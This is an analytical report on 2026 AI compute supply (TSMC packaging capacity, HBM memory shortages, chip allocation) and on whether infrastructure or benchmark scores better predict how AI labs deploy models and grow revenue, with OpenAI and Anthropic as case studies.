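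Demand had also changed since March. AI agents need ordinary processors as well as accelerators, and the newest server processors combine several dies in one package, so they compete with accelerators for the same packaging lines. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that on 1 July the bank Mizuho raised its forecast of TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month because of demand for server processors.

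In mid-October, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company would ensure enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. But later that month TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, which would make little sense if capacity were about to become plentiful. As of 23 November, its CoWoS lines were still full, and it was prioritizing AI accelerators and leaving server processor orders to other firms, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026).

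Still, SemiAnalysis is probably right that the packaging shortage will end first, because packaging is cheaper and quicker to expand. TSMC planned to spend 70% to 80% of its $60 billion to $64 billion capital budget for 2026 on advanced processes, and only 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Its new 3-nanometre factories in Tainan, Arizona and Japan will open between early 2027 and 2028. If Goldman Sachs is right about packaging capacity in 2027 and DIGITIMES is right about demand, TSMC will have about a quarter more packaging capacity than it needs. But DIGITIMES expects that capacity to reach only 220,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*. In that case, average capacity over the year would only roughly match demand.

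### The memory shortage

Memory may be the hardest of the three inputs to expand. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, according to Chiam and colleagues, and nearly four times in the HBM4 generation that arrived in 2026. When a company moves a wafer to HBM, it therefore removes far more ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM, which is how demand for accelerators raised the price of phones.

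The shortage of ordinary memory then made HBM harder to get. HBM used to earn memory companies much better margins, which gave them a reason to switch production to it. By March 2026, ordinary memory was about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts, or more so, and Chiam and colleagues expected buyers to have to pay more for additional HBM.

Weaker sales of phones and PCs won't free up much capacity for HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But the wafers used to make that memory would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, enough to cover 20% to 27% of demand. SemiAnalysis expected shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%.

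The Russian technology site CNews reported in *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) that by the end of October Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM4 output and expected the memory shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028. Jaejoong Kim, who runs Samsung's memory sales, said that later generations of HBM will use even more factory capacity because they need larger dies with more metal layers. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). One of its new plants, which costs $13 billion, will not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

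Memory companies benefit when buyers fear a shortage, and Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was almost nine times that of a year earlier. The companies' contracts are therefore firmer evidence of a shortage than their forecasts. Ten large customers have signed long-term agreements with Samsung, which says such deals cover 60% to 70% of its capacity. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 through similar agreements. CNews describes SK Hynix as practically sold out until 2029, but "more than half" is the safer estimate.

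CNews also reports an estimate that demand for HBM is about twice the supply. This probably overstates the shortage because of the double counting Altman warned about. Wei sees the same problem in forecasts from TSMC's customers. Wei believes each customer is telling the truth, but says "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth". They all expect to win, so TSMC plans for less than the sum of their forecasts.

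The amount of HBM in each accelerator is rising too. NVIDIA put 50% more in Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, than in the original Blackwell. With a fixed supply of HBM, a designer making this change can build only two thirds as many chips. But users may not be worse off, because the extra memory gives each chip more room for cached conversations. For inference, gigabytes of HBM may therefore be a better measure of supply than the number of accelerators, at least for chips that need HBM (some designs don't use any).

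### Who gets the capacity

NVIDIA had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, according to a DIGITIMES report described in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. That was more than half of TSMC's expected output and about two thirds of the capacity Goldman Sachs later estimated. The next-largest customers were Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, and AMD.

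In March 2026 Natarajan Ramachandran, a Broadcom product director, called TSMC's capacity a bottleneck that was in some respects "choking" the supply chain that year, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026). Ramachandran works on networking chips and didn't say how many TPUs Google was losing. But Broadcom had already reserved advanced wafers, HBM and substrates through 2028, which suggests that it saw a real risk of being unable to fill its orders.

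Google's position is improving. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, which also works on TPUs, to together need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, about 18% of the total. NVIDIA will need about 400,000 more than in 2026. If its 2026 bookings were accurate, that would give it 55% to 58% of the total, slightly less than before. Amazon is also gaining. Chen reports that its chip unit, Annapurna, received more 3-nanometre capacity after finishing more AI chip designs.

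These allocations show which companies' chips TSMC will make, but they are much less informative about which AI labs will use those chips. NVIDIA sells to nearly every lab and cloud company, so the chips from its half of the packaging could go to almost any of them. Broadcom's share is only slightly more informative, because Google's TPUs also go to cloud customers and to Anthropic. An analyst who saw TSMC move wafers from NVIDIA to Broadcom could reasonably expect Google and Anthropic together to gain, but would need to see their contracts to know how they will split the chips.

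Allocation is more useful for identifying who will be short of accelerators. A designer with no packaging or HBM reserved for 2027 cannot ship many accelerators that year, whatever it has announced. Labs that rent from several sources are less exposed because they can still use other designers' chips if one designer's run short.

### Alternatives to TSMC's packaging lines

Like TSMC, ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor can package advanced chips using similar processes, and NVIDIA used Amkor to package H200s for China. DIGITIMES expects demand for this kind of packaging at ASE and Amkor to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, five and a half times as much as in 2026. Much of the growth will come from two server processors, AMD's Venice and NVIDIA's Vera. Packaging these processors outside TSMC still leaves more of TSMC's capacity for accelerators.

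Estimates of this outside capacity differ widely. In June, investors cited by TrendForce expected outside firms to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry total close to 200,000 a month. But DIGITIMES' figures imply that customers needed only about 85,000 wafers from ASE and Amkor in all of 2026. DIGITIMES expects the two firms together to reach 65,000 a month only at the end of 2027. The June forecast was probably about a year too early, or it included firms that perform only some of the steps.

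Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies need to communicate, instead of placing everything on a large interposer. This can make large packages cheaper. In July Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that orders for the newer EMIB-T were growing and that it was meeting its yield and reliability targets. Amazon plans to use another version of EMIB for some of its Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use EMIB-T for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028, according to DIGITIMES.

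TSMC has welcomed the competition. Wei said in July that more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers, which are most of its business. But a chip packaged by Intel or Amkor still needs HBM, and nearly always logic from TSMC, so outside packaging can add accelerators only while wafers and memory are available. Outside packaging may also arrive late. In October Wei hinted that TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T and then could not get enough of it.

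### How forecasts of CoWoS capacity have fared

Packaging forecasts have a poor record. Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, reviews predictions from the start of the AI boom and calls packaging the clearest underestimate. In August 2023, one forecaster expected industry-wide capacity of 25,000 to 30,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2025 and thought packaging was unlikely to be a serious bottleneck after 2024.

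Bajarin finds that the 2025 figure was too low by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2, but that comparison uses another forecast, from January 2025, rather than an outcome. The error was a factor of 2.2 to 3 when measured against the estimates Epoch AI used for the end of 2025. The table also includes a mid-2025 DIGITIMES forecast of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026.

| Forecast made | For | Wafers a month | Later estimate |
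|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Second half of 2024 | 20,000 to 25,000 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| August 2023 | 2025 | 25,000 to 30,000 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| January 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | More than 80,000 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| Mid-2025 | End of 2026 | 88,000 | 120,000 to 140,000 |

The later estimates also come from analysts, since TSMC doesn't publish the figures. Even so, the errors are much smaller over shorter periods, and one is in the other direction. An analyst who treated the 2023 forecast as a physical limit would have expected less than half the packaging capacity that existed two years later. The forecast was too low mainly because TSMC can expand capacity in under a year once it sees the demand, and TSMC itself has had trouble predicting that demand. Tom's Hardware reports that by July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much production equipment as it had first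 estimated.

Some capacity estimates appear to disagree because one is a yearly average and the other is a year-end rate. In October 2026, analysts quoted both 106,000 and more than 130,000 wafers a month for the year. Both figures could be right, since capacity that rose steadily from about 70,000 at the start of the year to 140,000 at the end would average 105,000.

Forecasts for memory have missed by at least as much. A model published in 2024 projected 2026 sales of $214 billion for the two main types of memory chip. Bajarin now expects $550 billion to $570 billion, though much of the difference comes from higher prices. SK Hynix's prediction of a shortage until 2030 is longer-range than the packaging forecast that failed in 2023. Memory factories take longer to build than packaging lines, so the shortage is unlikely to disappear quickly. But the high prices are funding many new factories,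 and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that the industry will eventually have too many.

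## What do benchmark scores show about deployment?

Supplies of power, chips and memory limit how much work AI can do, but they don't indicate the quality of that work. Benchmark scores measure quality, but a model can score highly while being unavailable. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, four points ahead of any other model, but noted that it was unavailable. Anthropic later restored access.

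### What a score leaves out

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right under the testers' conditions. Some rankings combine several tests. For example, the version of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October is a weighted average of nine tests, in which office work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter.

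How much a company can do with a model depends on more than the score. Roughly,

tasks completed per hour = (tokens generated per hour ÷ tokens per attempt) × success rate

A benchmark score gives only the success rate. Tokens per hour depend on chips and software, and tokens per attempt vary greatly between models. Since June, Artificial Analysis has published the average cost, time and output tokens per task next to each score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's November model first of 74 on the index, with 65 points, but the model was also the most expensive of 73 and the second slowest. Each task cost $26.54 on average and took 44 minutes, compared with a median of 13 minutes for comparable models.

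Even these extra figures don't measure capacity. Prices include the developer's profit, and a tester's requests are a tiny part of the developer's traffic. The results would look much the same whether the developer could serve a thousand more users or a hundred million more.

### One model, several scores

Many models have effort settings that control how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five of them. Its index score rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, while its output grew 11-fold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million. It led the index at the highest setting, but at the lowest it would have ranked behind four other models that scored between 61 and 63 at their own highest settings. If index points behaved like success rates, a provider with a fixed supply of tokens could complete almost ten times as many tasks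 at the lowest setting as at the highest.

The last few points on a benchmark are often the most expensive. The table gives examples from Artificial Analysis, The Decoder and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The first two rows use the Intelligence Index, the third a coding test and the fourth a test of strategy and operations work.

| Higher-scoring option | Compared with | Lead | Cost ratio | Source |
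|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, highest setting | Fable 5.1, next setting down | 1 point | 1.4 | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | 5.7% | 2 | The Decoder |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | At most 0.5 points | About 5 | OpenAI |
| Fable 5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12 points | Over 100 | The Decoder |

These ratios compare what customers pay, which is only a rough guide to computation. DeepSeek may accept a thinner margin than Anthropic, for instance.

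Companies tend to advertise scores from their most expensive models and settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores at the highest available setting unless it notes otherwise, but recommends starting with a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday work. The blogger Zvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic suggests medium effort as the default. The headline scores therefore don't measure the service that customers get if they follow this advice.

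A model's effort setting can affect its score enough to change its ranking. The Decoder reports results for the earlier Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that ranks models by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Opus 5 was rated 1720 at its highest setting, well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1505, but 1470 at medium effort, just behind Sol. The setting also affects speed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 took 36 minutes per task at the highest setting and 26 minutes two settings lower.

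However, a higher score doesn't always need more computation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% at low effort, in a run that cost $38,166, and 62.7% at maximum effort, in a run that cost $26,098. The harness, which is the software that passes information to and from the model, mattered even more. With one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and no run cost more than $23,457. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with this one. A company with a better harness can therefore get both higher quality and more capacity from the same model.

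OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 also suggests how much token use can vary. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points ahead at 5% of the cost. Both companies charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges less for cached input, so the cost gap must come mainly from Astra using far fewer tokens. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Fable ran at its maximum setting and Astra did not, and that Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. At a lower setting, Fable might have cost much less and scored only slightly lower. Still, the cost gap may matter more for deployment than the 5.5 points, and a forecaster who looked only at scores would miss it.

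### Saturation and narrow leads

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer separate them. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at about PhD level, the best score rose from 8.3% at its launch in January 2025 to 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Fable 5.2 has since reached 74.2% with tools. ARC-AGI-3, which Willison notes came out in March 2026, was saturated within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and GPT-6 Astra's best score later in the year was 99.9%.

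Testers replace saturated questions with harder ones, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Three different Intelligence Index scores for Claude Fable 5 were published in the summer of 2026 (64.9, 60 and 62), presumably because the index changed. When Artificial Analysis moved to the October version, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) widened from 3 points to 12. That jump may reflect the choice of tests more than a sudden setback for open-weight developers.

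The leaders are also close together. In October the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55. Part of any such difference is luck in which questions the testers chose. For a test with n questions, of which a model gets a share p right,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The index gives a 40-question test a weight of 10% and a 70-task test a weight of 15%. If a model gets about half of each right, the standard errors are 7.9 and 6.0 percentage points. These two tests alone give the whole index a standard error of about 1.2 points. Some of this error cancels out when models answer the same questions, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

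A small benchmark lead, even a real one, may not attract many users. Once several models can do a job, customers can choose by price, speed or reliability, as David Hsu of Retool did when he switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. A forecaster can learn more from whether a model is among the leaders than from its exact rank.

### Getting the same task right every time

Average scores can also hide how often a model fails at something it can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google built a benchmark to measure this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and started each family from a question that at least one leading model had got wrong.

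The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated attempts at every variant in a question family. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already gotten wrong, so the results probably overstate how often these models fail at easy tasks in general.

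Cheaper models can be much less consistent, which matters because companies use them for high-volume work. *EarthRecord*, a November 2026 benchmark, tests models on changes in land use seen by satellite, with three attempts at each of 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91% of the questions right at least once and 85% right all three times. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic recommends for simple tasks such as sorting and routing, got 78% right at least once and 41% right all three times.

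Inconsistency limits deployment in a way that chip counts don't capture. If someone has to check every result, reviewers' time may run out before computing capacity does. More computation can help, for example by letting a model reason for longer, but 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. A model could also answer every question correctly and still be offline when a customer needs it. Kelly and colleagues define reliability as giving correct answers and explicitly exclude server stability.

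### The case for benchmarks: tests of paid work

The best argument for watching benchmark scores is that capable models create the demand that pays for infrastructure. Lenders financed Anthropic's chips because they expected customers to keep paying for its models. A company with a gigawatt of chips would have little reason to run them if its model couldn't do useful work.

Exams are an indirect way to judge usefulness, so *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on jobs that people had already been paid to do. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three human judges compare the two results, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable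 client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on about 21%. Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by seven points on the Intelligence Index, so a model with a modest lead on general tests can succeed on about twice as many projects.

To see why this could affect demand, suppose a client tries an AI first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. Trying the AI saves money if

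success rate × freelancer's price > cost of the AI's attempt + cost of checking it

The projects cost $633 on average. At a 2.5% success rate, the expected saving is about $16, and attempting and checking the work could easily cost more than that. At 41.3%, the expected saving is about $261. The true savings are probably lower, because agents may succeed more often on cheaper projects. The 2025 leader completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value. Even so, many jobs not worth giving to an AI in 2025 would have become worth trying a year later, and each attempt uses computation. A forecaster watching only power and chips would not see the resulting demand until companies had ordered more capacity.

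The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, and an agent's software, or harness, can affect its score. GPT-5 scored 1.7% with one harness and 0.8% with another, so some of the progress since 2025 may come from better harnesses. More importantly for deployment, a high score requires only the infrastructure used to run the test. The 2025 leader was Manus, an agent from a small company called Butterfly Effect. It completed about six projects, one more than agents using models from Anthropic and xAI, but this lead was not evidence that Butterfly Effect could serve more people than those companies could.

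### Do users follow the scores?

If better benchmark scores reliably brought more users, the highest-scoring models would also be among the most used. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American policy pays too much attention to building the best model, citing usage on two services. The most-used model in Cursor, an AI coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many different models, were Chinese.

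The Cursor figures are consistent with users choosing models for quality, since programmers who can switch easily may move to whichever new model is best. But these programmers would also switch for a lower price or faster service. The OpenRouter figures suggest that price matters a lot once a model is good enough. Graylin writes that the latest Chinese models were within a few percent of the leading American models at about a tenth of the price.

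Neither figure is a good measure of the whole market. OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic. It also attracts developers who want to compare prices, so cheap models probably do better there than elsewhere. A model sold at a tenth of the price would need ten times the tokens to bring in the same revenue. An analyst trying to separate the effects of quality and price would need scores, prices and paid usage for many models over time, and would have to allow for periods when a provider was rationing its service.

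Some large users can't switch to the top-scoring model whenever the rankings change. Graylin cites reports that the American military planned operations in 2026 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about 20 months old, because approving a new one for classified work can take more than a year. Organisations like this may deploy a high-scoring model only after newer models have overtaken it.

### Models that anyone can run

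Even heavy use of an open-weight model is weak evidence of its maker's own capacity, because any company with suitable hardware can download the parameters and serve the model, unless the licence forbids it. Cursor, for instance, built a coding model by further training Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Graylin notes that developers can't track in detail how people use models that run on other companies' machines. A popular open-weight model may therefore run mostly on chips that its maker neither owns nor rents.

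DeepSeek blamed V4-Pro's high price on a compute shortage, but that shortage applied to its own service. A cloud company with spare NVIDIA chips could offer the same model. The relevant infrastructure is therefore the total across all hosts willing to serve the model, and for the largest models each host needs expensive servers with a lot of memory.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score matters less for deployment than whether its weights are available. It scored highest in the open-weight category of Artificial Analysis' October index, with 46 points, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Until it does, customers depend on capacity that Moonshot controls or arranges. After the release, the number of people who can use the model could grow many times over with no change in its score.

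## Which kind of measure has followed deployment more closely?

Single cases are not enough for a fair comparison because they can favour either side, as with a popular model that its developer has to ration or a huge data centre whose owner attracts few customers. The record since 2023 is short, but it suggests that infrastructure is a good explanation for when a lab must limit its service, though a poor predictor of which lab's revenue will grow rapidly.

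### What a fair test needs

The test needs a measure of deployment, and every candidate has flaws. Tokens served are the closest to a direct measure of work done, but labs publish them only occasionally and don't all count the same things. User numbers give equal weight to someone who asks one question a week and someone who runs coding agents all day. Revenue figures are available for OpenAI and Anthropic at many dates, but they exclude free use and rise when a lab raises its prices. Usage limits, such as a cap on what a subscriber can do in five hours, suggest that demand exceeds capacity but not by how much. Revenue is probably the most practical measure of growth, with usage limits as a check on whether capacity is limiting that growth.

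The indicator also has to come before the outcome, so last year's power figures would have to predict this year's revenue. A useful indicator should be more accurate than a naive forecast, such as assuming that the lab will keep growing at last year's rate.

Tests over time and tests across labs have different weaknesses. Following one lab for several years keeps its business model and accounting roughly constant, but almost everything about a fast-growing company rises together, including headcount. Comparing labs at a single date removes that shared trend, but only about five labs have very large amounts of compute, and outsiders have to estimate most of the figures.

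The labs also account differently for cloud companies' sales of their models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and didn't pay for the computing.

### OpenAI's power and revenue

The best evidence for infrastructure comes from OpenAI's finance chief. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) lists the company's power capacity beside its run-rate revenue and writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute". The table adds Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute.

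| End of year | Power | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per GW | Compute | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | 103,000 H100e | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | 386,000 H100e | $15,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion | 1.74 million H100e | $11,500 |

Power and revenue both grew about tenfold, and revenue per gigawatt hardly changed. But the power figures are rounded, so the true 2023 value could be anywhere from $8 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt.

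The match also disappears if one counts chips instead of watts. Thanks to more efficient chips, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold, so its revenue per H100e fell by about 40%. A forecaster in 2023 who knew exactly how much compute OpenAI would have two years later, and multiplied it by the 2023 revenue per H100e, would have predicted revenue of $34 billion, far more than OpenAI earned. Revenue per H100e used for inference fell even further, because inference took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 (about half) than in 2024.

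Extrapolating from past revenue growth would have predicted 2025 revenue almost as well as using power. Revenue tripled in 2024, so a forecaster could have expected it to triple again, to $18 billion. Multiplying 1.9 GW by $10 billion per GW gives $19 billion, which is slightly closer to actual revenue, but at the end of 2024 the forecaster would first have had to predict the 1.9 GW.

The figures also do not show that power caused the revenue. Friar describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models bring in customers, and their payments fund more compute. OpenAI also commits capital in stages as it sees demand. When a company buys capacity this way, its power and revenue will rise together even if customers care only about the quality of its models. Friar believes that more compute would have brought faster growth. That may be true, but testing it would require a period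 when capacity changed for reasons unrelated to demand.

The ratio of revenue to power may have held in 2026 too. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run-rate revenue had passed $40 billion by late August. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 GW of power by the end of the year. If its power was growing steadily towards that range, OpenAI had about 3.6 to 4.1 GW in August, which again gives $10 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. This is only weak support, because the power figure is based on forecasts and not on disclosure.

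### Anthropic's shortage and the Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic's case comes closer to an experiment, because the company visibly ran short of capacity and then got a lot more at once. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude were reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowance faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had said that a default setting for how the model thinks was now lower.

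In the same article, Lennart Heim explains that flat-rate plans cause this trouble because someone who uses an AI service ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much, which wasn't true of earlier internet services. Heim thought that the labs preferred rationing to raising prices, and that OpenAI could offer more generous limits because it "simply" had more compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic cut its peak-hour limits, OpenAI said it would double its own. In spring 2026, then, the two labs' relative capacity was a good guide to which one would have to turn work away.

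Anthropic's shortage was partly a result of its own caution. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* reports that Amodei said in February that a lab could go bankrupt by buying compute for revenue that arrived a year late. His example was a company that bought $1 trillion of compute and earned only $800 billion. Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10 GW over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30 GW in 2025 alone. A lab's power contracts reflect its own guess about demand. Anthropic guessed too low, so anyone who forecast its revenue from its contracts would have guessed too low as well.

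On 6 May Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the site would provide more than 300 MW and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paid plans, ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers and raised limits for developers using its Opus models.

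A 300 MW site could allow Anthropic to double its limits, even though it already had about 1.4 GW, because most of its existing compute wasn't used to serve users. Epoch AI puts the site at about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. At most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending went on serving users, which would be about 400,000 H100e of its end-2025 total. Using the whole site for serving would therefore have increased serving capacity by up to about three quarters. The true increase was probably smaller, because Anthropic had added other chips since December. Doubling a limit also doesn't double use, since many subscribers never reach it.

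The timing is strong evidence that capacity had been limiting the service, although the new chips can't have been the only reason for the change on 6 May. Anthropic raised the limits before it had access to all the new chips, and it also credited its other recent deals. It may have been willing to run closer to its maximum once it knew that more capacity was coming. The price also suggests a shortage. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

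Someone who had watched the site since 2024 would have expected it to serve users of xAI's Grok models, so they could have measured its power correctly and still been wrong about whose deployment it would support. In *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Ji quotes Elon Musk explaining that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was less convinced and called the deal a blow to the idea that Grok would remain a frontier model.

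### What power failed to predict

Anthropic's revenue and capacity did not grow at similar rates, which suggests that capacity was not the main limit on its revenue. Its run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Most of that rise came before the Colossus 1 deal, while the company was rationing its service.

Anthropic's power capacity is less certain than its revenue. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 has a wide range, 1.0 to 1.9 GW, partly because the central figure of 1.4 GW comes from OpenAI, a rival. The later power figures in the table are based on the assumption that capacity grew steadily from 1.4 GW to the 3.5 GW expected for 2026.

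| Date | Run-rate revenue | Power | Revenue per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $9 billion | 1.4 GW | $6.4 billion |
| End of May 2026 | Over $47 billion | 2.0 to 2.3 GW | $21 billion to $23 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 2.4 to 2.6 GW | $25 billion to $27 billion |

At December's revenue per gigawatt, the power available in May would have brought in $13 billion to $15 billion. At OpenAI's ratio of $10 billion per gigawatt, it would have brought in $20 billion to $23 billion, still less than half the actual figure. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption of steady growth, because even if Anthropic had the full 3.5 GW by May, its revenue per gigawatt would have more than doubled in five months.

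Spending on compute gives a similar picture and avoids the guesswork about gigawatts. Anthropic spent 251% of its revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Combining those ratios with the revenue figures in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* and other reported totals gives:

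| Quarter | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.8 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $1.70 |

Between the first and fourth rows, compute spending grew about tenfold and revenue about 45-fold. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic explained that it had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so the amount did not change when demand surged. By that account, its infrastructure in early 2026 reflected what it had expected in late 2024 and early 2025.

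The podcaster Dwarkesh points out in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that when a lab's revenue grows much faster than its compute, as Anthropic's did, the difference must come from some combination of higher profit margins, more expensive compute and a larger share of compute for inference. Anthropic's margins changed far more than the share of its compute spending that went to serving customers. After paying for serving, it kept 12% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. Serving took at most 44% of compute spending in the first period and at most 27% in the second, so the revenue growth did not come from moving compute from research to customers.

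Better hardware also contributed, because newer chips can serve far more agents than would be expected from their peak speeds. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index of how many agent requests a chip can handle at once, each with 262,000 tokens already in its cache. By this measure, the capacity of all the AI chips ever sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their total peak speed grew only 2.6-fold. An analyst who used the index would have underestimated revenue growth by less. But better hardware probably explains less of Anthropic's growth than of the industry's, because nearly three quarters of the measured capacity was in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, while Amazon's Trainium2 probably accounted for more than half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025.

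The rise in margins is the best evidence for capability. Dwarkesh argues that a lab can charge well above its costs only if customers think its model is clearly better than the next best. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical level of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this to the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's annual revenue grew from at most tens of millions of dollars to $1 billion.

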